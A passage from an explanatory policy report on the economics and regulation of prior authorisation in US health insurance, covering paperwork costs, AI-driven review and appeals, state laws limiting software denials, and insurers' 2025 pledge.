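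The cost of the paperwork can be roughly estimated from the number of requests. In the survey that Brot and colleagues used, each request cost the doctor's office and the insurer about $22 combined. Medicare Advantage plans receive about 1.6 requests per member a year. At that rate, paperwork for the roughly 280 million people in private and Medicaid plans would cost about $10 billion a year. If instead about a million practising doctors each handled 2,000 requests a year, as the American Medical Association's survey suggests, it would cost about $45 billion.

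The lower figure leaves out most drug requests, though it is also based on the assumption that younger people need as many approvals as older ones. The higher figure is probably too high, because the survey covered only doctors who regularly deal with prior authorisation. The published estimate of $33 billion to $35 billion is possible but towards the top of the range.

CAQH, an industry group that tracks administrative work, estimates that doctors and insurers spend $75 billion a year on all their routine medical transactions, from checking coverage to paying bills (CAQH, 2025). Prior authorisation is unlikely to account for nearly half of that, so the $35 billion probably includes work that CAQH doesn't count.

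CAQH also found that only 40% of prior authorisations were fully electronic, compared with 98% of bills. Sending a request electronically saves a doctor's office 15 minutes compared with fax, email or post. Yet CAQH (2026) estimates that switching the rest to electronic requests would save $461 million a year nationally, which is a small part of a cost in the tens of billions. Most of the work may be finding the records and arguing the case. Unlike a better web form, a language model could do that work.

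### Why a payer's saving may not be society's

Suppose an insurer refuses to cover a $2,000 scan for three patients. The first goes without the scan, which would have been useless. The second pays for it out of pocket. The third also goes without, and doctors find a tumour a year later than they would have with the scan. The insurer saves $6,000. Society saves $2,000 on the first patient and nothing on the second, and the third patient's loss may be far larger than the price of the scan.

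Premium estimates treat all three refusals alike. Patients who receive treatment and then learn that the insurer won't pay are in the second patient's position. Unell (2026), in *AI Denials & AI Appeals*, reports survey results in which about 43% of people said that a denied claim had led to medical debt, and half of the bills were for $1,000 or more. (The 43% must refer to people who had a denial, because only 21% of those surveyed reported one for themselves or a relative.)

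Adding the estimates together would also count some money twice, because the $266 billion for administrative complexity already includes the cost of the paperwork. The extra Medicare spending that CBO estimates pays for care that has some value to patients.

### Who keeps the savings

| Coverage | Who keeps averted spending at first | How others may benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Insured employer or individual plan | The insurer | Lower premiums at renewal, or refunds |
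| Self-funded employer plan | The employer | Higher wages or lower employee contributions |
| Medicare Advantage | The plan | Extra benefits, or lower bids and so lower Medicare payments |
| Medicaid managed care | The plan | Lower state and federal payments when rates are next set |
| Traditional Medicare pilot | The government, after paying the contractor | Lower taxes or public borrowing |

Competition pushes private insurers to pass savings on, though less so where few insurers operate. So does a federal rule that makes them spend at least 80% or 85% of premiums on care and improving its quality, or refund the difference. An insurer already at that minimum can't keep the savings from further denials indefinitely, but it can still gain by charging less than its rivals and attracting more customers.

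Medicare Advantage plans may use part of the savings for extra benefits, according to a Milliman study of what the plans offer. When they do, the savings from refusing one member a rehabilitation stay in effect help pay for other members' extra benefits.

Savings by self-funded employers are the hardest to see. The insurer Sun Life said that its AI and digital health tools, along with other cost controls, saved the company and its self-funded clients more than $68 million in 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Insurers Move AI Upstream Into the Care Decision* (2026). The total doesn't show how much of this the employers saved, or how much came from refusing care rather than from patients no longer needing it.

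Passing savings from insurers to customers doesn't change the total gain to society, but it determines whether the people who risk a wrongful denial get anything in return.

### When review becomes cheap

Cheaper reviews let an insurer check more requests and make it profitable to check less expensive services. If a review costs $50 and the insurer refuses 5% of requests, it saves money only by reviewing services that cost more than $1,000. If software cuts the cost of a review to $5, that threshold falls to $100.

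Insurers have room to expand prior authorisation, since even the broad list in Busch and Muller's model leaves out 74% of medical spending. In Medicare Advantage, at least one insurer required approval for 31.8% of the services that Medicare's doctor and outpatient coverage pays for, according to a study cited in RealClearHealth's *Prior Authorization: AHIP’s Commitments* (2025). If each insurer copied the longest list among its competitors, many more patients would need approval without anyone inventing a new requirement. Mello and colleagues describe the fear that cheaper reviews could "supercharge a flawed process".

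So far insurers report the opposite, an 11% cut in prior authorisations, or about 6.5 million (AHIP, 2026). That implies a starting total of about 59 million, only slightly more than the 53 million requests that Medicare Advantage plans alone received in 2024, so the count can't cover the whole market. The cut may still be real, but insurers made it under political pressure, and review will still cost less after that pressure fades.

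If insurers keep their promise of faster answers in 2027, patients should at least wait less for approvals. The promised 80% is a share of electronic approvals, not of all requests, according to the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *2026 will bring progress on simplifying prior authorization*. An insurer could therefore keep the promise while denying more requests and taking just as long over each denial.

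### Software on both sides

Doctors and hospitals are buying software too. CAQH found that more than half of health plans and a quarter of doctors' practices and other providers now use AI for some purpose. AI makes it cheaper for doctors to send each request and contest each refusal.

In January 2026 the Peterson Health Technology Institute brought together leaders from hospitals, insurers, technology companies, investment firms and federal agencies to discuss the results. They agreed that AI may reduce what a single organisation spends on prior authorisation, according to Healthcare Economist's *How are payers and providers using AI?* (2026). But Fierce Healthcare's *AI speeds up prior auth, coding while driving higher costs* says organisations were reporting more transactions and higher costs. Shryock (2026), in *Why AI may be making your administrative burden worse*, describes the risk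 of "bot wars", in which insurers' and providers' software exchange more messages without settling whether the patient needs the treatment.

This claim rests on what informed people said in a private meeting rather than on measurement, and many of them sell or buy the software. It is plausible because either side would be worse off if it alone gave up its software. A hospital would lose appeals it would otherwise have won, and an insurer would pay for more requests.

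Insurers and hospitals also dispute billing, through which hospitals can recover some of what they lose to denials. A Blue Cross study found that AI-assisted coding had added $942 million in costs through 2025 by producing too many claims for complex care (Emerson, 2026, *Hospitals say they’re losing the AI billing war*). The companies that make these tools blame the billing system instead (LaPointe, 2026, *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*). The $942 million is small compared with the tens of billions that insurers attribute to prior authorisation. But insurers have responded to higher AI-driven spending by cutting the rates they pay, according to TechTarget, and those cuts also affect hospitals that never used the tools.

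### Do easier appeals correct errors?

Patients can now get help with an appeal for little or no money. Unell lists a free tool, Fight Health Insurance, and another, Claimable, that charges about $40 an appeal. GetMyYes' *Health Insurance Appeal Help, Step by Step* advertises a full set of appeal documents for $5 or $20.

Appeals often succeed. Unell gives success rates from about 35% in marketplace plans to over 80% in Medicare Advantage. *Half of Denials Get Reversed* (Potter, 2026) reports a Bloomberg analysis of 2025 data from five large insurers, which found that patients won about half of their appeals. These figures don't measure how much an AI tool improves a patient's chances, and Mello and colleagues found little concrete evidence of how well such tools work.

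Estimates of how many people appeal also conflict. In the survey that Unell describes, about half of the privately insured people who reported a denial said they appealed, while 11.5% of prior authorisation denials in Medicare Advantage were appealed. The survey included refused bills, and some people may have counted a phone call as an appeal.

The earlier estimate for Medicare Advantage was that patients did not appeal 925 of every 1,000 denials, and that 105 of those 925 were wrongful. If patients appealed all 925 and insurers judged every appeal correctly, insurers would reverse 105, or about one in nine. If each appeal cost the two sides a combined $150, an invented figure, correcting one wrongful denial would cost about $1,300. That is little compared with the cost of a stay in a rehabilitation hospital, but far more than the cost of the $112 walker in the inspector general's audit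 that an insurer refused to cover.

But insurers don't judge appeals that precisely. They reversed 34 of the 47 correct denials that patients appealed. If they kept conceding at that rate, they would reverse about 760 of the 1,000 denials, including most of the correct ones. They would save much less from denials, so they would probably start contesting appeals they now concede. Patients with good cases would then face a harder process than the few who appeal today.

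Easier appeals could still improve the original decisions. In the earlier example of an insurer's incentives, refusing necessary care stopped being profitable once appeals reversed 70% of wrongful denials. Appeals can't reverse close to 70% while most people don't file one. Whether easier appeals correct errors or only increase the number of appeals therefore depends largely on whether insurers respond by denying fewer good requests. A regulator could check this by auditing denials before and after appeals increase.

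### A national ledger

The table sets out annual amounts where an estimate exists. "Empty" marks effects for which none of the national estimates gives a figure.

| Item | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Averted spending, employer and individual plans | $37–54 billion; full range about $17–106 billion | Busch and Muller, without insurers' overhead and profit |
| Averted spending, Medicare Advantage and Medicaid | Empty | CBO estimated only the effect of changing the process |
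| Paperwork, all private and Medicaid plans | $10–45 billion | Rough calculation above; published totals are $33–35 billion |
| Wrongful denials, Medicare Advantage | 200,000–550,000 denials | Estimate from the inspector general's audit |
| Wrongful denials, other coverage | Empty | |
| Health lost through wrongful denials and delays | Empty | |
| Injuries avoided because patients did not get risky care | Empty | |
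| Refused care that patients pay for themselves | Empty | |
| Later treatment made necessary by a refusal | Empty | |
| Savings and lost benefit from deterred requests | Empty | |
| Net effect of AI on any of these | Empty | |

The filled rows aren't enough to show whether the country gains, but they show how much the answer depends on the empty ones. The roughly 178 million people in Busch and Muller's estimate would account for about $6 billion to $29 billion of the paperwork costs. Subtracting that from the middle estimates of averted spending leaves $8 billion to $47 billion. Suppose that 13.3% of the refused spending was on care that met the coverage rules, as in the Medicare Advantage audit, and that the rest was on care with no value. Prior authorisation would then produce a net loss if the average value of the wrongly refused care exceeded a threshold of between 1.6 and 6.6 times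 its price.

That calculation assumes that all the savings come from denials. In the Medicare drug study, for every patient whom the insurer refused, about eight went without a drug because nobody asked for approval. If the same is true of scans and surgery, an estimate based on denials leaves out most of the care that prior authorisation prevents, both needed and useless.

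## What laws require and whether they change the errors

American states regulated prior authorisation long before insurers used trained models, and most of the recent laws extend the old rules to software. The rules cover who may refuse care, what that person must consider, what the insurer must publish, how fast it must answer and how it may pay reviewers. Hardly any regulate the threshold that determines which requests a person reviews.

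### Who may deny a request

California's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024) prohibits software from making decisions to "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or another competent licensed professional must make those decisions after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. California had already reserved such denials for licensed professionals, so an insurer that obeyed the old rule did not have to change who signs them. The bill's new requirements are for the software, which must not discriminate and must be open to inspection.

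Four states passed laws in 2025, according to Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026). Earlier drafts of Arizona's bill dealt with AI in claims decisions, but the final version simply requires an insurer's medical director to review each medical-necessity denial individually, as the AMA reports. Becker's Payer Issues' *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026) lists seven more, six of which limit how software may refuse care:

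| State | Main requirements | In force from |
|---|---|---|
| Washington | Only a licensed professional may deny; AI may not be the sole means of denying, delaying or changing care | June 2026 |
| Iowa | AI may do the first review but may not be the sole basis for a denial, delay or downgrade | July 2026 |
| Alabama | AI may not decide alone; insurers must disclose its use | October 2026 |
| Colorado | A qualified professional must review AI denials; periodic audits for accuracy | January 2027 |
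| Georgia | Coverage decisions may not rest solely on software | January 2027 |
| Utah | Reviewers must use independent medical judgment; insurers must publish approval and denial figures | January 2027 |

"Sole basis" is a weak standard. A physician who reads a model's summary, sees nothing wrong and signs has arguably supplied a second basis.

Even the strict version lets the insurer choose which requests to review. In the earlier two-stage example, human reviewers made every denial, so the system would satisfy a signature rule. Yet wrongful denials rose from 790 to 4,700 when the insurer sent 40% of requests to review instead of 10%.

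A regulator is unlikely to apply California's ban on software that "delays" care to the score threshold for automatic approval, although the wording could in principle cover it. A request that scores just below the threshold waits for a reviewer, while the software immediately approves a nearly identical one that scores just above. But treating that wait as a banned delay would outlaw every system that approves some requests instantly and reviews the rest.

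A signature rule can still help by making denials more expensive if reviewers read the file, though California's law sets no minimum reading time. At a hypothetical $150 an hour, 20 minutes of a physician's time costs $50, while the 1.2 seconds reported for Cigna's PxDx costs 5 cents. A $50 review would make it unprofitable to refuse a cheap blood test but would hardly change the profit from refusing a $3,000 scan.

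### What the reviewer must consider

Medicare Advantage plans must decide each case on the patient's own circumstances. Since 2024, they have also faced limits on using their own coverage criteria, which CMS (2024) introduced to bring plans closer to traditional Medicare. CMS has also outlined guardrails for their use of AI, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). Under guidance from February 2024, a plan may use software to forecast how long a patient will need post-acute care, but it can't end coverage on the forecast alone and must reassess the patient.

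That guidance forbids the crudest use of a tool like nH Predict, but it has less effect when a forecast only influences how soon someone considers ending coverage.

California similarly bars software from basing its determination "solely on a group dataset". A scoring model easily passes this test, whatever its threshold, because it learns from a group but uses the individual patient's diagnosis and history as inputs.

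Limits on an insurer's criteria have more effect on errors, because they change which requests count as necessary. Many of the wrongful denials in the inspector general's audit came from criteria that insurers had added. But if an insurer drops such a criterion and keeps its target denial rate, it has to deny other requests instead. In the earlier example, halving the share of unnecessary requests while keeping the target at 10% raised the share of denials that were wrongful from 53% to about 73%.

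CMS also proposed AI guardrails for Medicare Advantage, but in April 2025 it announced, with the rules for 2026, that it would not finalise them (CMS, 2025). CMS's *Contract Year 2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Final Rule* (2026) lists no provisions on AI.

### What insurers must publish

The federal rule that produced the denial rates described earlier covers medical items and services but not drugs, and it requires insurers to report only percentages. In April 2026, CMS (2026) proposed extending the rule to drugs and requiring counts alongside some of the existing percentages. With counts, analysts could weight average denial rates by the number of requests instead of the number of members, which would avoid the distortion in KFF's 12% figure for Medicare Advantage.

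Publishing denial figures might restrain an insurer that fears bad press, but the effect would be slow. If an insurer tightened its threshold in January 2027, the figures for that year would not be due until the end of March 2028. An average over all services can also hide a sharp rise in denials for one of them. CMS had proposed collecting denial data by service and making plans' internal criteria public, but left both out of its rules for 2026, according to the American Society of Hematology.

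Washington requires annual reporting on AI-aided denials, according to RISE's *AI health insurance laws*, and Utah will require insurers to disclose their use of AI on their websites, according to PYMNTS's *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions*. The number of denials reported in Washington depends on what counts as "AI-aided". An insurer that counts only denials its software recommended could report none if its model only picks the files for review.

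For 2027, CMS has removed a requirement that might have exposed some errors. Medicare Advantage plans were supposed to have a health equity expert on the committee that oversees utilisation review. The expert had to analyse prior authorisation policies every year, and the plan had to post the results (ASTRO, *CY 2027 Proposed Rule Rescinds Utilization Management Analysis*, 2025). CMS dropped the requirement as part of an effort to reduce regulatory burden. An analysis of denials by patient group could have revealed gaps like the one Gandhi and Shi found between patients of small and large providers.

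The provision most relevant to thresholds is in California's law, which lets the regulator inspect an insurer's software. An inspector could ask for every threshold the insurer had used, and when and why each was changed. The law also requires insurers to review the software periodically "to maximize accuracy", but doesn't define accuracy, so an insurer could measure it as agreement with its own past decisions.

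### How fast they must decide

The 2024 federal rule gives Medicare Advantage and Medicaid plans seven days to decide an ordinary request and 72 hours to decide an urgent one. CMS now proposes the same limits for federal marketplace plans from October 2027, and 24 to 72 hours for their decisions on drugs. California allows five business days, or 72 hours if the patient faces a serious threat.

When the time limit for a decision starts matters as much as how long it is. In California, it starts once the insurer has the information it reasonably needs, so a request for another document can prolong the wait. The proposed federal limit for marketplace plans would start when the insurer receives the authorisation request. That would protect patients from an open-ended wait, but it would also give insurers more reason to deny a request if the file is still incomplete near the deadline.

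A deadline makes a strict threshold harder to apply. An insurer that sends 40,000 of 100,000 requests to review needs about 13,300 hours of staff time at 20 minutes a file. It could meet the deadline by hiring more staff, sending fewer files to review, or cutting the time per file to four minutes, which would reduce the total to about 2,700 hours. Patients gain when fewer files go to review but probably lose when each review is shorter. A regulator who checks only time stamps can't tell which option the insurer chose.

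### How reviewers may be paid

Federal rules already limit, for some plans, the kind of savings-based pay that Dave Jones, the former insurance commissioner, criticised to ProPublica. Medicaid regulations require states' contracts with managed care plans to bar paying individual or corporate reviewers in ways that encourage them to deny medically necessary care. Affordable Care Act regulations, which also cover most self-funded employer plans, forbid basing a reviewer's hiring, pay or promotion on how likely that person is to support denials.

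The rule on individual reviewers does little to restrict thresholds, because the people who set them don't review requests. It also doesn't cover a demand for 15 decisions an hour, which isn't payment for denials. The Medicaid rule is broader because it applies to companies. A risk contract like eviCore's seems to create the incentive that this rule forbids, although the company could reply that it profits only by refusing unnecessary care. Traditional Medicare's pilot, by contrast, pays contractors out of the spending they avert.

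A flat fee would weaken the incentive but not remove it, because a review company would still have to show enough savings to get its contract renewed.

### Exempting doctors with good records

A 2021 Texas law exempts a doctor from prior authorisation for a service if the insurer approved at least 90% of the doctor's recent requests for it. The Medicare pilot is introducing a similar exemption for doctors with at least ten requests. No threshold applies to the exempted requests, most of which should be good ones.

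Ten requests say little about a doctor, though. If each request has the same independent chance of approval, the chance of getting at least nine out of ten approved is:

| Doctor's long-run approval rate | Chance of qualifying |
|---|---|
| 80% | 38% |
| 90% | 74% |
| 95% | 91% |

More than a third of the doctors who would normally fall well short of the 90% standard qualify by luck, and about a quarter of those who would normally meet it do not qualify.

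The insurer's threshold also affects which doctors qualify for an exemption. In the two-stage example, doubling the share of requests sent to review raised the denial rate from 6% to about 10%. That would lower the chance of an exemption from 88% to 74% for a doctor with an average mix of patients, even if the doctor changed nothing. To keep its total savings, the insurer would have to refuse more requests from doctors who are not exempt.

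Exemptions can also lead doctors to order more scans of doubtful value. With no new requests to review, the insurer would have to audit a sample of an exempt doctor's patients afterwards to notice the increase.

### Plans that the rules miss

State insurance laws generally don't apply to self-funded employer plans, because federal benefits law overrides them. Illinois's 2026 law, for example, expressly excludes these plans. The federal rule that requires certain insurers to publish denial rates doesn't cover them either. Federal law also largely overrides state rules for Medicare Advantage. A California patient's rights could therefore depend on who pays the insurer.

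A state can still set terms for its own workers' coverage. Connecticut announced AI rules for its state employee health plans in September 2026 (Golvala, 2026, *CT announces AI regulations for state employee health plans*).

Insurers can also refuse payment at the billing stage, which rules on prior authorisation don't cover. Illinois's law, which takes effect in 2028, concerns downcoding, in which an insurer pays a bill as if the doctor had provided a cheaper service. Jocelyn Austin of New York spent weeks in an addiction treatment centre after the insurer Independent Health approved the admission. The centre later sent a bill for more than $12,000 because Independent Health had not paid, according to KFF Health News' *Insurers Hedge on Trump-Backed Pledge To Improve Denials Process*. The approval letters had warned that authorisation did not guarantee payment. Independent Health said that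 the services differed from those it had authorised and that the records did not support the bill.

### What breaking the rules costs

Connecticut fined eviCore $16,000 for 77 violations, or about $208 each. In the earlier example, an insurer gained $1,300, after allowing for appeals, by refusing a $3,000 treatment that the patient certainly needed. A $208 fine would leave the insurer most of that gain even if the regulator caught every case, and Connecticut reviewed only 196 files.

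The comparison is rough because a violation of the review rules is not always a wrongful denial. Regulators can also hurt a company in other ways, such as by publicising their findings. Two trade associations periodically check eviCore against industry standards, and it could lose clients if it lost their accreditation. California's regulator can impose a penalty for each failure, and the law lets it set the amount. A wilful violation by a health plan is also a crime there.

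Medicare can put more financial pressure on insurers through its star ratings, which determine bonus payments to Medicare Advantage plans and fall when a plan loses cases at outside review. CMS is removing 11 measures from the ratings, many of them about administrative processes. If those include the measures on appeals, insurers will have less reason to concede bad denials. In November 2026 CMS also proposed changes for 2028 that would cut star-rating payments by more than $100 billion over a decade, according to *CMS proposes $100B cut to Medicare Advantage star ratings pay* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026). Smaller bonuses would also reduce how much a plan loses from a low rating.

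### The federal effort to override state laws

In late 2025 President Trump issued an executive order intended to limit state AI rules. It directs the Justice Department to identify and challenge state laws that conflict with federal AI policy, according to the National Health Law Program's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform*. Earlier that year, Congress had rejected proposals to limit state AI laws.

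An executive order can't repeal a state law, so an override would need a court ruling or an act of Congress. Federal law has left most insurance regulation to the states since 1945. States passed the seven laws of 2026 despite the order, but the threat of a lawsuit may discourage stricter ones. Insurers that operate nationwide have a fair complaint that definitions and reporting duties differ between states, but Congress would have to write the single national standard that would fix this. As of May 2026, Holland & Knight found no significant federal statute on AI in health care. The bill to make Medicare Advantage plans report more about their denials had cleared a House committee by July.

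### The insurers' case and their pledge

Insurers argue that tighter rules would raise spending and slow approvals. SmartBrief's *AHIP26* (2026) reports that AHIP's chief executive, Mike Tuffin, said prior authorisation applies to 7% of medical services and guards against waste. He blamed delays on outdated manual processes. Axios' *Prior authorizations fell after insurer pledges* (2026) reports that 65% of providers in a survey by the insurer Aetna agreed that prior authorisation has a legitimate role.

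The Congressional Budget Office's original $16.2 billion estimate for the Medicare Advantage bill gives some support to the argument about spending. Although the argument about slower approvals would be strong against a law that required a person to make every decision, it is weak against the state laws above, which restrict denials but still allow automatic approval. Georgia's law expressly authorises insurers to automate tasks, according to National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026).

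In June 2025 dozens of insurers offered voluntary changes instead. Mehmet Oz, who runs CMS, told them, "You fix it or we're going to fix it," Newsday reported. NAIC's *Prior Authorization Industry Initiative* (2026), a presentation by the insurers to state regulators, sets out six commitments and the progress by June 2026:

| Commitment | Progress |
|---|---|
| Require approval less often | About 11% fewer prior authorisations in 2026 |
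| Honour a previous insurer's approval for 90 days | In effect, by the insurers' account |
| Explain denials clearly | In effect, by the insurers' account |
| Have a clinician review medical denials | "Reflects existing practices" |
| Give 80% of approvals in real time | Due in 2027 |
| Adopt a common electronic format | Due in 2027; eight insurers had not signed up by April 2026 |

One of those eight, EmblemHealth, told KFF Health News in June that it would sign.

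The 11% cut, or 6.5 million requests, is the most concrete result. AHIP puts the reduction in Medicare Advantage at more than 15%. But insurers agreed to count changes made since January 2024, about 17 months before the pledge, so part of the cut might have happened without it. The figure excludes prescription drugs, and AHIP has not detailed which services no longer need authorisation. Healthcare Dive notes that insurers had set no numerical target.

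Insurers say they concentrated their cuts on services with clear guidelines and "strong utilization patterns", which probably means services they nearly always approved. If they had refused 1% of the 6.5 million dropped requests and 7.7% of all 59 million, the cuts would prevent about 65,000 of 4.5 million denials, or 1.4%. At $22 a request, they would also save about $140 million of paperwork, a worthwhile saving, but nearly all wrongful denials would remain.

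In the American Medical Association's latest survey, only a third of doctors expected the pledge to make a meaningful difference. Only 24% agreed that suitably qualified clinicians review medical denials, according to the AMA's *Only 1 in 3 doctors trusts insurers’ prior authorization promises*. Insurers and doctors may mean different things by "qualified", since the insurers never promised a reviewer from the treating doctor's specialty. Oz had also spoken of public dashboards to track progress, but KFF Health News found none a year later.

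### Whether any rule has reduced the errors

Medicare Advantage insurers denied 6.4% of requests in 2023 and 7.7% in 2024, the first year of Medicare's limits on plans' own criteria. This rough comparison shows that the limits did not stop denials from rising, but they may have made denials more accurate. If 13.3% of denials were wrongful before the change, as in the 2019 audit, that share would have had to fall below about 11% for wrongful denials per request to decrease. Repeating the audit on recent denials would show whether it did.

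A ban on prior authorisation is a much stronger rule than a required signature, but Hu and colleagues' study of state bans for buprenorphine suggests that even a ban may change little. This assumes that insurers obeyed the bans.

Because the new state laws start at different times, researchers could test them by comparing denial rates in marketplace plans in Alabama and Utah with rates in states without such a law, before and after each start date. A large fall would be surprising, because insurers say that clinicians already review every medical denial. To learn whether the laws change the errors, researchers would also need the share of requests that each insurer sends to review and an independent check of a sample of its denials.
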